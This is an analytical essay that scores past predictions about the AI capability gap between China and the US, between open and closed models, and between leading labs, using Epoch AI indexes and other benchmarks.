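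The essay had better evidence than most. It pointed out that WuDao 2.0, a Chinese model that Forbes had admired for having ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, had an inflated parameter count because it combined several models. Baidu had launched its Ernie Bot with prerecorded examples, and users found that it struggled with simple arithmetic. Of the Chinese models whose chips could be identified, 17 used Nvidia's and three used Chinese ones. The essay also predicted that censorship would hinder Chinese models. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that a chatbot could not count to ten, because eight and nine together suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests.

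None of this measures the gap in months. The one available measurement came from Ding, in an interview published in the magazine Asterisk the same month as the essay. He put the lag for GPT-3 at one and a half to two years, less than the essay's "at least two or three". The lag then shortened. Chinese developers took 14 months to match GPT-4, doing so 11 months after the essay appeared, and the gap on Epoch's index has never been longer than that 14 months. If "years" means at least 24 months, the essay was right that China was behind but overstated the gap.

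The error is understandable, because in June 2023 the last completed catch-up was the one with GPT-3. Ding also had a reason to expect the next one to be hard. OpenAI had turned GPT-3 into ChatGPT partly by having people rate the model's answers and training it towards the ones they preferred. Ding had seen nothing like this in a review of 26 Chinese models from 2020 to 2022, and he suspected that it took engineering know-how that nobody could learn from a paper. Within about a year, Chinese developers had learned enough to match GPT-4.

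The essay also compared Chinese labs to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who would slow down if the leaders did. That claim is still open. American progress nearly stopped for a year after GPT-4, and Chinese labs kept improving until they matched that model, but they were still catching up during that time. The claim is about a follower with nobody left to copy, and no Chinese model has yet been in that position on Epoch's index.

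The size of the lead matters to the essay's argument. A country that is two years ahead can accept rules that delay its companies by six months, but the same rules would use up almost all of a seven-month lead.

Other experts based their forecasts on censorship alone and did worse. Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, predicted after Ernie's launch that Chinese models as a whole were unlikely to "approach the level of ChatGPT", according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*. That prediction had proved wrong by May 2024. Chinese chatbots refuse political questions, such as those about Tiananmen Square, but they can still solve mathematics problems, and the indexes mostly measure that kind of ability.

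Ding was also right earlier, in 2019, when he said that people exaggerated China's AI abilities (Vanian, 2019, *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*). The conventional wisdom then was that China was close to leading the world, but the time Chinese labs later took to match GPT-3 confirmed his view.

### The forum post-mortem

After DeepSeek's success, a member of LessWrong, an online forum with many readers who worry about AI risk, collected quotations from people who had played China down. The post, *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, accuses the community of having been confidently wrong in one direction and never admitting it. The member chose the quotations after the outcome was known, so they don't show how often forum members were wrong. Two of the people quoted replied in the comments with context that changes the meaning of their words.

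The post's main example is Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner who had said there was "no appreciable risk" from non-Western countries. Leahy replied that he had said it on a podcast two years earlier, when only American companies were racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what a human mind can. Others had joined since. He was describing who was in the race and gave neither a gap nor a date, so his statement cannot be scored as a forecast of capability. Still, anyone who took it as a guide to the next two years would have been badly misled.

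The second reply came from a writer with the username garrison, who had been criticising a Reuters story about a 793-page report. In the story, one of the report's commissioners said that China was "racing towards AGI". Garrison found no evidence for this in the report, which mentioned AGI only a few times, always when recommending that the United States race to build it. He added that he was not asserting the opposite. He was complaining about missing evidence, so the post should not have listed his comment as a prediction.

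The other quotations are harder to judge. A user called Eva_B had written that China had "neither the resources nor any interest" to compete with the United States on AGI. The post gives no date for this. The part about resources now looks wrong, since Chinese companies have stayed within about half a year of the American frontier. The part about interest still has expert support. Chan told a committee of the House of Representatives in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI and wanted AI as a general-purpose technology for industry and services. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the forum, had also made a claim about Beijing's aims, arguing, in one commenter's summary, that China's rulers would prefer narrow AI that they could control.

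The collection shows that people often predicted how far Chinese companies would get from what the Chinese government seemed to want. DeepSeek's success did not depend on Beijing wanting AGI. One commenter said that hardly anyone had heard of the company before its V3 model, so a correct forecast would have had to be something like "some Chinese lab will do something great soon", which sounds too vague to take seriously.

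The post's defenders then overestimated China's position. One commented that China was "now in the lead", but no Chinese model has ever led Epoch's index.

### Predictions that China would lead or win

The oldest of these predictions came from the Chinese government's plan, as Americans read it. Schmidt summarised it in 2017 as saying that China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. CNAS's *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) also gave 2025 as the date on which China said it would lead, and criticised the Americans who scoffed. Government targets are not quite forecasts, but if these are scored as forecasts, the first two dates were wrong and the third is not yet due. The sceptics were right about the dates but wrong to dismiss China, which went from two years behind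 to half a year behind.

The investor Kai-Fu Lee made the best-known private case that China would overtake America in *AI Superpowers* (2018). Roach (2023) summarizes his argument as being that America was about to lose the advantage it had from inventing the algorithms, because China had more data and was better at putting AI to use. Lee's argument was at least as much about applications as about the best model, so an index of model capability can test only part of it. That part was wrong, because American companies still produced the most capable models eight years later. Roach also noted that large language models benefit from a free flow of ideas, which gave China's leaders a dilemma that Lee had not had to consider.

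Warnings of this kind often came with a policy request. Eric Schmidt said in August 2020 that China would lead unless Washington spent billions more on research (Vanian 2020, *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"*). Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors (Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). Neither statement can be scored, because each speaker could say afterwards that the government had listened, or that it had not listened enough.

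In November 2025, Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, said that "China is going to win the AI race", and blamed Western cynicism, export restrictions and China's easier access to energy. Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI developers use, and export controls kept it from selling its best products in China. Nolan (2025), in *Is China about to win the AI race?*, pointed out that Huang might have an interest in saying so. Soon after his remark, Nvidia published a statement in which he put China "nanoseconds behind America".

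Huang's prediction has no date and no definition of winning, so it cannot be scored. The correction is a figure of speech, but if it means that the two countries were practically level, it was wrong. Kimi K2 Thinking, the best Chinese model of that month, was about seven months behind on Epoch's index. Huang's argument about energy is better than his conclusion. Nolan reported that Microsoft had chips in storage because it could not find the power to run them. Still, spare electricity helps only a country that has the chips to use it, and Nolan thought China had "probably not just yet" won.

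The headlines of 2026 are easier to check, because they describe the present. In April Rogelberg reported Stanford's finding that China had "nearly erased" the American lead. In late May Thorbecke (2026), in *DeepSeek Is Running Three AI Races at Once*, wrote that the government's tests showed the gap widening, though CAISI itself had not said so. Seven weeks later, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Axios ran the headline "China just erased America's AI lead". Over those three months, China's lag on Epoch's index shrank by only about a month.

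The Axios headline was wrong on every index that gives a gap in months. The article itself was more careful. It described K3 as having caught up with models that had defined the frontier "just weeks ago", and mentioned that OpenAI and Anthropic had stronger systems on the way. A lag of weeks is defensible for everyday programming, but broader measures show a longer one.

By mid-September, Associated Press' *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S.* (2026) had softened this claim, saying that China "appears to be erasing" the lead. It quoted the China scholar Samm Sacks calling the gap "narrow and fragile". "Narrow" is fair, but "fragile" is less so, because Chinese developers had by then spent nearly two years close to the frontier without passing it.

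Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* states that the gap had narrowed from 12 to 14 months to roughly two to three, while American export controls were getting stricter. The starting figure agrees with Epoch's 14 months in May 2024, but the end figure is about half of what Epoch's index showed in spring 2026. The report was therefore right that the gap had narrowed but overstated by how much.

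### Judgements that held up

The statements that held up best gave a range or a limit. In March 2025, six weeks after the panic over DeepSeek, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote that it was "unrealistic to expect a lead of more than a year or two", even with very aggressive export controls. According to Lim (2025), *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have 'narrowed' AI gap with U.S.*, Allen reasoned that DeepSeek's technical advances were real, some of them new to American labs, and that China was obtaining chips through smugglers and shell companies while it built up its own industry. He still favoured the controls as the best way to keep whatever lead the United States had.

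His forecast has been right so far, because the gap has stayed well under a year. But it was an easy forecast to get right, since his limit was two to four times the true figure and a gap of either one month or 20 months would have fitted. It was most useful for correcting people who still hoped that controls would give the United States a lead of several years.

*Measuring the US-China AI Gap*, published by the security company Recorded Future in May 2025, said that Chinese models were probably three to six months behind, that the lag was shortening, and that China was unlikely to overtake the United States sustainably by 2030. Recorded Future based its estimate of the lag on a month-by-month comparison of the top Arena-style ratings in each country, along with benchmarks and expert opinion. For the 2030 forecast, it reviewed funding, regulation, talent, adoption, model performance and computing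 power, and found that China was not clearly ahead in any of them.

DeepSeek's R1 was still the best Chinese model when the analysts published. Adding the three and a half months since its release to its lag at that time, it was about four and a half to eight months behind on Epoch's index. The analysts' range overlaps with this but is a little low, as estimates based on votes tend to be, and I count it as right. Their claim that the lag was shortening did not hold for the rest of 2025, when the lag rose and fell without a trend. Their forecast for 2030 can't be judged yet. They also expected Chinese models to lead "at times or in some sectors", and Kimi K3 topped Arena's front-end code ranking in July 2026.

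By 2026 this had become the common view. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* put the American lead at roughly seven months, and cited DeepSeek's admission that V4 trailed the best models by three to six months. In September, *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported that Western experts generally said about six months, which matched the figure on Epoch's index at the start of that month. Unlike Schmidt in 2023, these experts had published measurements to consult.

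Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a meeting in Beijing in January 2026 that there was a less than 20% chance that any Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years, and that even 20% was very optimistic, Liu reported in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*. His main reason was the American advantage in computing power, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Unlike Huang's forecast, Lin's has a probability and a deadline. A forecast of 20% would get a Brier score of 0.04 if no Chinese company has overtaken the American leaders by January 2031, and 0.64 if one has.

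### Revisions and reactions to the latest release

Experts sometimes changed their estimates because they had learned from their mistakes, and sometimes because they were following the news. Those who named the assumption that had failed, and then kept their new view, were more likely to have learned something.

Schmidt passed the first test in late 2024, when he said that he had been wrong and had put too much faith in chip controls. He did less well on the second. In September 2025 he argued that the controls had constrained China's pursuit of AGI (*'Major Geopolitical Issue'*). That December he wrote in *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race* (2025) that American labs still led at the frontier, and he warned at Harvard that China might fall behind for lack of money (Chang, *Schmidt says China's AI ascent is losing lift as capital thins*). Five months later he said that the controls had become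 less effective. His largest changes of mind came within weeks of a Chinese release, though each view is reasonable on its own and the controls may well have mattered more in some years than in others.

Schmidt last changed his estimate after the release of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which he took as evidence that China had come within six months. His estimate was close to correct, but V4 was weak evidence for it. CAISI found the model to be eight months behind, further behind than the best Chinese model of the same month. CFR's analysts saw no sign in it that China was closing the gap and thought the gap might be widening.

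Repeating one estimate from May 2025, and ignoring all later news, would have described the gap in 2025 and 2026 better than the headlines did. The middle of Recorded Future's range that month was four and a half months. Chinese models set seven new records on Epoch's index from then until Kimi K3, and across those seven the estimate would have missed the middle of the measured range by one and a half months on average. The largest miss would have been about two and a half months, on Kimi K2 Thinking. The comparison makes this method look slightly better than it was, because the lag is shortest on the day a new model comes out.

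## Claims that open models would never catch up

Many forecasters expected open-weight models to fall steadily further behind closed ones, mainly because of money. Training a frontier model costs more every year, and a company that gives its model away can't charge people to use it. They expected that eventually only companies selling access would be able to pay for the next model. Those companies have also stopped publishing their training methods, so everyone else has to rediscover them with fewer chips.

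Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers of open models, combined. The gap in capability did not grow to match. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert, a researcher and prominent advocate of open models, called it surprising that the top closed models had not pulled further ahead with so much more compute.

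### What people predicted

An early forecast that open models would catch up came in a memo by Luke Sernau, a Google engineer, which leaked in May 2023 under the title *We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI*. A moat, in business slang, is an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. Sernau argued that closed models were only slightly better than open ones and that the gap was closing astonishingly fast. His evidence included a chart of scores GPT-4 had given to chatbots' answers, in which Vicuna, a small open model, got more than 90% of ChatGPT's score.

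That chart overstated how good Vicuna was. SemiAnalysis, a firm that covers chips and AI, later re-ran old models on the benchmarks of their time. It found that Llama-2-70B, which Meta released two months after the memo and which was five times Vicuna's size, was far behind GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then ran the free version of ChatGPT. GPT-4 stayed ahead of every open model for another year after Llama 2's release. Sernau was right that open models would get close, but he badly underestimated the lead they had to make up.

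Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known pessimistic remark in Delhi in June 2023, though he wasn't talking about open weights. An investor asked whether a small Indian team with $10 million could build a serious general-purpose model. Altman replied that it was "totally hopeless" to compete with OpenAI at training such models, and that it was the team's job to try anyway. Journalists revived the quotation after DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million. That figure leaves out research, staff and the purchase of chips, and DeepSeek was never as small as the team the investor described. If Altman meant that no outsider could compete, he was wrong within about 18 months, but there is no clear counterexample yet to what he said about a team with $10 million.

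Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based his forecast on secrecy more than cost. In *Situational Awareness*, a long essay of June 2024, he wrote that open projects had kept up because the leading labs published their methods. He expected open source to have a much harder time competing now that the labs were keeping their best ideas to themselves. The first big test came in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, an open model of the same kind, and published its method.

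One case doesn't refute the argument, since other secrets may last longer. Aschenbrenner gave no number or date, and "a much harder time" could describe almost any gap, so the forecast cannot be scored.

Mark Zuckerberg made the boldest forecast for open models in a July 2024 open letter, which TIME quoted. He expected future versions of Llama, Meta's family of open models, to become the most advanced in the industry starting in 2025. He also answered the financial argument against open models, saying that Meta makes its money from advertising, so giving away a model doesn't undercut its business as it would OpenAI's.

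### Epoch's three studies

Epoch AI's three main estimates of the lag between open and closed models were about a year in November 2024, about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch changed its method over that period, so the apparent sharp fall and later levelling off may partly reflect the change in method.

In the first study, Ben Cottier and colleagues compared leading models' benchmark scores and training compute. Cottier told TIME that the best open model performed as well as closed ones "with a lag of about one year". His team's main example was Llama 3.1 405B, which came out 16 months after the first version of GPT-4 and matched it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that the lag ranged from about five to 22 months, depending on the task.

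*Beyond the Binary* adds that Epoch expected the gap to close rapidly. TIME linked that expectation to Llama 4, which Meta was widely expected to release openly. DeepSeek released V3 seven weeks after TIME's article and R1 less than four weeks after that. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 but did not regain the lead among open models.

The October 2025 study used the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI averaged open models' lag over the range of scores and got 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3). The average gap in points was seven, with an interval of zero to 14. Because the study covered almost three years, the "three months" figure did not measure the lag in October 2025 itself.

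In May 2026 Epoch AI averaged the lag over days, from 1 January to 28 May, instead of over scores. It refitted the index to random samples of the benchmark results to test whether an older closed model was significantly better than an open one. If the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these refits, Epoch counted it as having caught up. An open model that is probably weaker can therefore count as level, so this rule gives a shorter lag than the stricter one.

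Averaging over days gives more weight to long waits than averaging over scores does. If open models take a year to gain the last two points they need to match a closed model, that year gets little weight in an average over scores but a lot in an average over days. Given this difference and the wide interval in the earlier study, the rise from three months to four is too small to count as evidence that the gap widened.

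### How much of the fall came from changing the index

The fall from a year to three months is harder to interpret. GPT-4 had a long lead on every measure. Open models took 14 months to match it on Epoch's index, 16 months in Epoch's 2024 study, and more than a year on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

Estimates of how far open models trailed closed ones in mid-2024 depend on how Llama 3.1 405B is measured. In the 2024 study, it was the model that finally matched GPT-4, which suggests that open models were about a year behind. On Epoch's index, it scored 129.7, level with the month-old Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, which suggests that open models had caught up.

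In October 2024 the State of AI Report cited Llama 3.1 405B as the reason the gap between open and proprietary models "appears to be no more", as Air Street Press (2024) summarised it. But a month later Epoch used the same model to show that open models lagged by about a year.

Even on Epoch's index, the parity lasted only seven weeks. It ended on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, so the State of AI Report's claim was already out of date when the report appeared. OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December. Epoch AI found that o1 beat Phi-4, the best downloadable model Epoch had tested at the time, by 20 percentage points on a set of hard science questions and 29 on competition mathematics.

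How much the gap narrowed depends on the index used. On Epoch's own index it hardly changed, averaging 3.5 months for 2023 to 2025 and four months for early 2026. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found that it fell from a peak of 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 3.4 months with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks and finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025, only weeks after it was widest on the Artificial Analysis index.

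Part of the fall is therefore real, and part comes from the change of index. Open models took a long time to match GPT-4, but they did so during 2024, and no wait since has been as long. Comparing Epoch's three headlines would still overstate how much open models gained after November 2024.

A trend line on a single index can mislead in the same way. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extrapolated the shrinking lag between open and closed models on one Artificial Analysis index to zero on that date. The date has passed, and closed models are still ahead. The post's author had also doubted the extrapolation and repeated the calculation on 18 Artificial Analysis benchmarks. The average lag across them was flat, at just under five months.

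### Private tests and hacking tests

Open models lag further behind closed models on tests that their developers can't see. *How far behind are open models?* puts them four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. Epoch gives this as one reason its own estimate of a four-month gap may be too low, since developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to public tests.

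Lambert assumes that Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks because they want to be seen as always close behind the leaders. In his newsletter, Interconnects, he names WeirdML and the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2 as benchmarks on which open models are far behind. He also calls it naive to attribute the models' success to tuning for benchmarks, because they do unexpectedly well on many obscure tests too.

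Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI models with its own hacking tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, put the best open models four to seven months behind the frontier. In internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. The institute gave every model five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model five months older.

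The lag was longer when a model had to plan a whole attack. One test was a 32-step network attack, like the one in the Kimi K3 tests, which the institute thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4 Pro and not the best closed model of its time at hacking. The range of four to seven months therefore describes the best open model, and V4 Pro was more than seven months behind on this test.

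Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in *Import AI 465*, took the longer lag as a sign that open models can look strong and still generalise less well than closed ones. His company sells closed models, but private tests also suggest this. AISI was more cautious because it had only a few long exercises and couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

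These results don't show that the gap in hacking will keep shrinking. AISI warned that it could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a separate cyber index. That is near the top of AISI's range, though the tests differ.

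Some security work shows almost no gap between open and closed models. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) reports that the best open and best closed models differed by at most 0.04, on a scale from zero to one, on CTI-REALM, a benchmark in which models work with intelligence about cyberattacks. On one stage, two open and two closed models all had perfect scores, so that stage could not have revealed a difference between them. In the first stage, the scoring rule affected which group scored higher. Under the benchmark's original rule, the typical open model scored 0.63 and the typical closed model 0.43, but under a new rule they scored 0.63 and 0.70.

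### The best open models came from China

Forecasters on both sides mostly had Meta in mind. If frontier models cost too much to give away, Meta was the obvious exception, because it was a very rich American company with another source of income. Optimists expected Llama to close the gap, and pessimists expected Meta to give up. TIME's November 2024 article mentioned Alibaba and other Chinese developers in only one sentence, which noted that their open models were reportedly competitive with American ones.

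The assumption still seemed reasonable shortly before DeepSeek released V3, when Epoch AI named the French model Mistral Large 2 and the American model Llama 3.3 70B as the best open models on the Artificial Analysis index.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) compares the best open model from each region on Arena and on the Artificial Analysis index. On both, China passed the United States in late 2024 and was still ahead in January 2026, when the data end. The report dates the crossover on Arena to December 2024 and credits it to DeepSeek V3. Lambert campaigns for more American investment in open models, so the finding suits his cause, but other people produced the scores.

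Users took longer to switch. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Total downloads of Chinese models passed those of American ones in late July 2025, seven months after the crossover in capability. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million. Alibaba's Qwen family had 942 million and Llama had 476 million. Automated systems download the same small models repeatedly, so these figures overstate how many people use them.

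Scientists' choice of models supports the trend. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Dunivin searched 21 million scientific articles for signs that researchers had used a language model. Among papers that relied on a single family of models, Llama's share fell from 12% in 2025 to 8.6% in the first half of 2026, while Qwen's reached 22%. Researchers at Chinese institutions account for much of Qwen's rise, so it partly reflects a change in who is writing the papers.

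The Chinese models also undermined the argument about cost, because they were far cheaper to train than forecasters had assumed a frontier model must be. Epoch estimates that training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice as much as GPT-4. DeepSeek V3, a better model, took 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of GPT-4's total. Developers who need less compute can afford to give away more. Openness also helps Chinese companies commercially, because foreign customers who would never send data to a server in China can run the models in their own countries.

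The argument about money was more accurate about Meta. In April 2026 the company released Muse Spark, but only through its own service. The model scored 155.1 on Epoch's index as it stood that May, ahead of every open model at the time. Alibaba had already restricted Qwen3-Max in the same way. Companies do feel pressure to close their best models, and the supply of open models now depends on a few Chinese developers resisting that pressure.

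### Caught up, or a steady distance behind

Open models drew level with closed ones on Epoch's index for seven weeks in 2024 and have stayed close behind since. A forecast that they would never draw level was therefore wrong on that index, though not on the tests in Epoch's 2024 study. It is wrong on every broad measure to say that open models had caught up in 2025 or 2026, even after the release of Kimi K3.

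The claim that open models would stay a fixed distance behind has been right, give or take a couple of months. In early 2026, after Zhipu released GLM-5, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the gap was holding steady at about six months, even though a new open model prompts talk of convergence every few months. His figure is consistent with Epoch's estimate of four to six months, but slightly smaller than the gap measured on private tests and long hacking exercises.

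To keep the lag steady, open models had to improve as fast as the frontier, which has risen by about 14 points a year on Epoch's measure since late 2024. Pessimists had predicted that open models could not do this without the leaders' compute. They have been wrong so far, but could still prove right if the spending gap keeps growing.

The lag is longer for people who want to run a model on their own computer. Kimi K3 is open, but with 2.8 trillion parameters it needs data-centre hardware. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

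| Date | Forecast or claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Sernau: closed models have a slight edge that is vanishing fast | GPT-4 stayed ahead for another year, then the lag fell to a few months | Right in direction but wrong in size |
| June 2023 | Altman: hopeless for a $10 million team to compete with OpenAI | No clear case of such a team succeeding | Not yet due |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner: open source will have a much harder time competing | Lag of about four to six months in 2026 | Cannot be scored |
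| July 2024 | Zuckerberg: Llama becomes the most advanced model from 2025 | Llama lost the lead even among open models | Wrong |
| October 2024 | State of AI Report: the gap is no more | o1-preview had reopened it a month earlier | Wrong |
| November 2024 | Epoch AI: the gap will close rapidly | Fell from 9.8 months to about three on the Artificial Analysis index, with little change on Epoch's | Right on the first index, wrong on the second |
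| Early 2026 | Lambert: a gap of about six months is holding steady | Four to six months on Epoch's index | Right |
| 2026 | Doubleword's trend line: no gap on 3 December 2026 | Closed models still ahead | Wrong |

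## Claims that one company would pull away for good

Some forecasters predicted that one leading company, or a small group of them, would get so far ahead that nobody could ever catch up. On Epoch's index, OpenAI led for about a year with GPT-4, and no company has led for longer than six and a half months since. Open models have also stayed close behind models from companies that spend ten times as much.

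### Anthropic's pitch to investors

The clearest claim comes from Anthropic's investor slides, which leaked in April 2023. TechCrunch's *Anthropic's $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI* (2023) quoted their forecast that companies that trained the best models of 2025/26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Anthropic was then a startup, founded by former OpenAI researchers, that hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years. It planned a model called "Claude-Next", ten times as capable as the strongest AI of the day, and expected to spend a billion dollars on it over 18 months, according to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*.

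Anthropic estimated that its planned model would need about 10^25 FLOP of compute, which TechCrunch described as several orders of magnitude more than the biggest models of the time had used. But GPT-4, released three weeks earlier, had already used about twice that much, according to a later estimate by Epoch. In April 2026, DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with almost exactly 10^25 FLOP, and that model was eight months behind the frontier.

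The forecast assumes that a company's lead helps it get further ahead. A better model earns more money, which pays for more chips. It also writes code and runs experiments for the company's researchers, so the next model arrives sooner and helps even more.

This feedback is not enough to make a lead permanent, as an invented example shows. A leader and a follower each gain 14 points a year on some index, and the follower is seven points, or six months, behind. The leader's models then become good enough to double the speed of its research, to 28 points a year. The position a year later depends on when the follower speeds up too:

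| When the follower's research doubles in speed | Gap in points | Backward-looking gap | Forward-looking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once, because it can rent the leader's model | 7 | 3 months | 3 months |
| Six months later, when its own models are good enough | 14 | 6 months | 6 months |
| Never | 21 | 9 months | 18 months |

In the second case, the follower repeats the leader's progress and stays six months behind, even as the gap in points doubles. A newspaper might well report the wider gap as the leader pulling away. The leader pulls away for good only in the third case, where it has something the follower can't rent, copy or build later. A company might gain such an advantage by keeping its best models to itself.

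The forecast is also ambiguous because Anthropic wrote "companies", in the plural. It may have meant that a single winner would emerge, or that a small group would shut out everyone else while its members kept overtaking each other. The difference would matter a great deal to investors deciding whether to fund one startup.

### Who led in 2025 and 2026

If one company had pulled away for good, it would have held the top place on a broad index for longer and longer, and its rivals would have fallen further behind with each generation of models. The table shows which company led Epoch AI's index from March 2025 to June 2026. The first four rows use the scores of December 2025, and the last two use those from mid-2026.

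| Company in the lead | From | Overtaken by | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 25 March 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 22 |
| OpenAI (o3) | 16 April 2025 | xAI's Grok 4 | 84 |
| xAI (Grok 4) | 9 July 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 | 29 |
| OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro) | 7 August 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
| Google (Gemini 3 Pro) | 18 November 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro | 23 |
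| OpenAI (GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro) | 11 December 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 180 |

Some of these margins are tiny. Grok 4 beat o3 by 0.7 points in the December 2025 scores and tied with it in the mid-2026 ones. When Fable 5 came out, Epoch scored it one point above GPT-5.5 Pro, according to ProPakistani, but it was 0.3 points below in the mid-2026 scores. It's safer to say that a rival had drawn level on each of these dates than that it had clearly taken the lead.

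OpenAI's most recent lead lasted six months and could have been mistaken for the start of a permanent one. In late April 2026, its GPT-5.5 Pro was five points ahead of the best model from any other company, but Anthropic closed that gap in 47 days.

Anthropic is the best counterexample to the idea of a single winner. It had not led the index since June 2024, so by its own argument it should have been unable to catch up with OpenAI and Google, which made the best 2025 models. Meta also narrowed its gap to the frontier, from 11 points with Llama 4 in April 2025 to three points with Muse Spark a year later.

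The forecast is therefore wrong if it meant a single winner. If it meant a group that outsiders couldn't catch, it can't be judged yet, because the "subsequent cycles" only begin in 2027. A fair test would compare the best model from inside the group with the best from outside it at the end of 2026, 2027 and 2028. Anthropic would be right if the outsiders' lag in months grew each time, and wrong if any of them caught up. The Chinese developers, the largest set of outsiders, have not caught up so far. Epoch AI found that they trailed the American frontier by seven months on average from 2023 to 2025, and never by less than four.

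### OpenAI's head start and Google's chips

In 2023 GPT-4 was the strongest evidence that a lead could last. If Altman meant his "hopeless" remark that June to cover well-funded rivals as well as small teams, Anthropic disproved it within nine months. Its Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, scores 126.6 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 125.8 for the original GPT-4.

OpenAI led for another long period after it introduced reasoning models in September 2024, until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had come within a point of OpenAI's o1 a month earlier. Other companies have caught up with OpenAI several times, contrary to claims that none would, but it has still led more often and for longer than any of them. Anyone who predicted in 2023 that it would usually be ahead has been right.

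Others expected Google to win because it had the most computing power. In August 2023, the SemiAnalysis article "Google Gemini Eats the World" predicted that by the end of the year Google would put five times as much compute into training as GPT-4 had used. This forecast about compute implies a lead in capability only if the company with the most compute always builds the best model.

Google led twice in 2025, for about three weeks each time. The December 2025 scores also put Gemini 1.5 Pro ahead for just under four months in mid-2024, but they give its May and September versions a single score, and Epoch's later account puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet ahead that June. By either account, Google had not led for four months at a stretch by mid-2026.

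Epoch's estimates of training compute suggest why Google's chips did not give it a lasting lead. Models trained with a new method have more than once outscored models trained with much more compute. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used about 18 times as much compute as GPT-4, yet it scored five points below the reasoning model o1, which had come out two months earlier. Grok 4 used more than seven times as much as GPT-5 and scored about three points less, although the compute figures for both models are speculative. Training compute is only part of what a company needs, and Google's chips also help it run experiments and serve customers cheaply.

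### Elon Musk's deadlines for Grok

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it is now part of his company SpaceX. He has predicted which company will lead in AI, and by when, more often than any other executive discussed here. He has also been unusually willing to say when his models fell short.

xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 as the "smartest AI in the world", according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). Epoch's index supports that description, at least as a tie, for the 29 days until OpenAI released GPT-5. Musk replied to GPT-5 by saying that a stronger version, Grok 4 Heavy, was already smarter, and that Grok 5 would be out before the end of 2025 and "crushingly good" (Deccan Chronicle's *Grok 4 Is Smarter Than GPT-5*). Grok 5 had still not appeared in November 2026.

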